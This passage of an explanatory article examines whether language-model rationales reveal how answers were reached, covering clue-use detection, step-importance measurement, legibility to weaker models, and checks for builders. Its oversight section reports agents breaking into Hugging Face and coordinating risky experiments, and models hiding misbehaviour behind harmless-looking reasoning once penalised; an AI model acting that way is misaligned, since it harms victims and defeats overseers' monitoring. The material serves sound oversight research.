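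Another model could usually tell from the rationale whether the solver had used a clue, which is a more useful result for oversight. It caught 99.3% of clue use, and about 99% even when the clues needed no written reasoning. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine solutions. The rarer clue use is, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. If one rationale in 1,000 involved a clue, the model would flag about 39 of them, and 38 would be false alarms.

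### Steps that look important

A person may want to know which step of a rationale decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals this. They cut a rationale off before and after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached the original answer:

importance of a step = share reaching the same answer after it − share reaching it before

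In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in two sentences that look equally important. The first check, of the problem set-up, had no effect on the share. The second check found a sign error in the position of a point and raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the share by more than 10 points. In mathematics solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. Language models acting as judges were poor at finding these steps. The best one scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the random variation in the measurements.

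Training the judges on this task helped mainly with wrong solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the solution was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. So a judge may help find where a wrong solution went wrong, but can't reliably identify the step that made a right one succeed.

"Importance" is used narrowly here. If a model always writes 4 × 6 = 24 for the baker problem, that step has zero importance because the model would have written it anyway, even though the solution needs it. Low importance is therefore no reason to delete a step or leave it unchecked.

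For the same reason, Du and colleagues go too far when they describe some problems as effectively solved before the response begins. These are problems where the response was likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, and the share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% with thinking mode on. But the model still wrote out its reasoning every time it finished a solution, so the figure can't show that it could have answered without doing so.

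They also used this measure in a hint test with 100 questions about whether a person had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of rationales contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, this fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. The hint had mostly fixed the model's answer in advance, regardless of the steps it wrote.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well a weaker model, or perhaps a person, could follow its rationale. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave partial traces from 12 reasoning models to two weaker models and measured how often the weaker models could then solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, but its traces ranked second to last in usefulness. Across all 12 models, accuracy and usefulness had a weak negative correlation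 of −0.39. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had the third-highest accuracy and the most useful traces.

### Reading rationales for oversight

Developers and outside investigators still read rationales for signs of misconduct. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' thinking traces and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited one another for risky experiments, as Puduppully and colleagues note. In a September essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Dragan argued that reading such reasoning is valuable but that developers could easily lose that ability.

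An investigator can learn about a model's plan from a rationale full of invalid steps, provided that the plan appears in it, but a doctor or mathematician who relies on the rationale's argument needs the steps to be right.

Training can remove the evidence that investigators look for. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that when developers penalise a model for bad reasoning in its rationale, it may keep misbehaving while writing harmless-looking text. Results from one model also may not hold for its successors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

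### What a user or builder can check

Verifying a rationale starts with checking its steps. An invalid solution can contain correct arithmetic, as many of the iGSM traces did, so the reader also has to check whether the question justifies each calculation. For a factual question, the reader has to look up each claim in a source other than the model. If there are too many steps to check, choosing some at random is safer than letting a language model choose the ones that seem important. Checking the steps can show that an argument is valid, but not that it produced the answer.

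A builder should score the answer and the rationale separately and report how often each combination occurs. Right and wrong answers might each come with valid or invalid steps, and accuracy measures only the answers. The test should include problems as long and unfamiliar as those the system will face in use, because a model that writes valid steps on easy problems may not do so on hard ones.

To find out what influenced an answer, the builder can change the suspected influence and run the question again. If removing a user's opinion from the prompt changes the diagnosis, the opinion mattered, regardless of the rationale. The builder needs several runs with and without the opinion to tell its effect from random variation. If the model's thinking section is available, the builder should examine it as well as the final explanation.

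Automatically built demonstrations need checking even if the system scores well. An Auto-CoT prompt has at most eight demonstrations, so a person can read them all. Reading them would have exposed the two wrong answers in the published GSM8K prompt. For a larger collection, a random sample gives a rough upper limit on the error rate. If a reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen demonstrations and finds no errors, the true rate is probably below 5%, because a collection with 5% errors would produce a sample with no errors only about one time in 20 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

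The sample should include questions from every cluster, and the reviewer should record the type of each mistake, since the model is more likely to copy a mistake that several demonstrations share. The builder can then correct any mistakes and run the original and corrected prompts on the same labelled questions to see whether the mistakes affected the answers.
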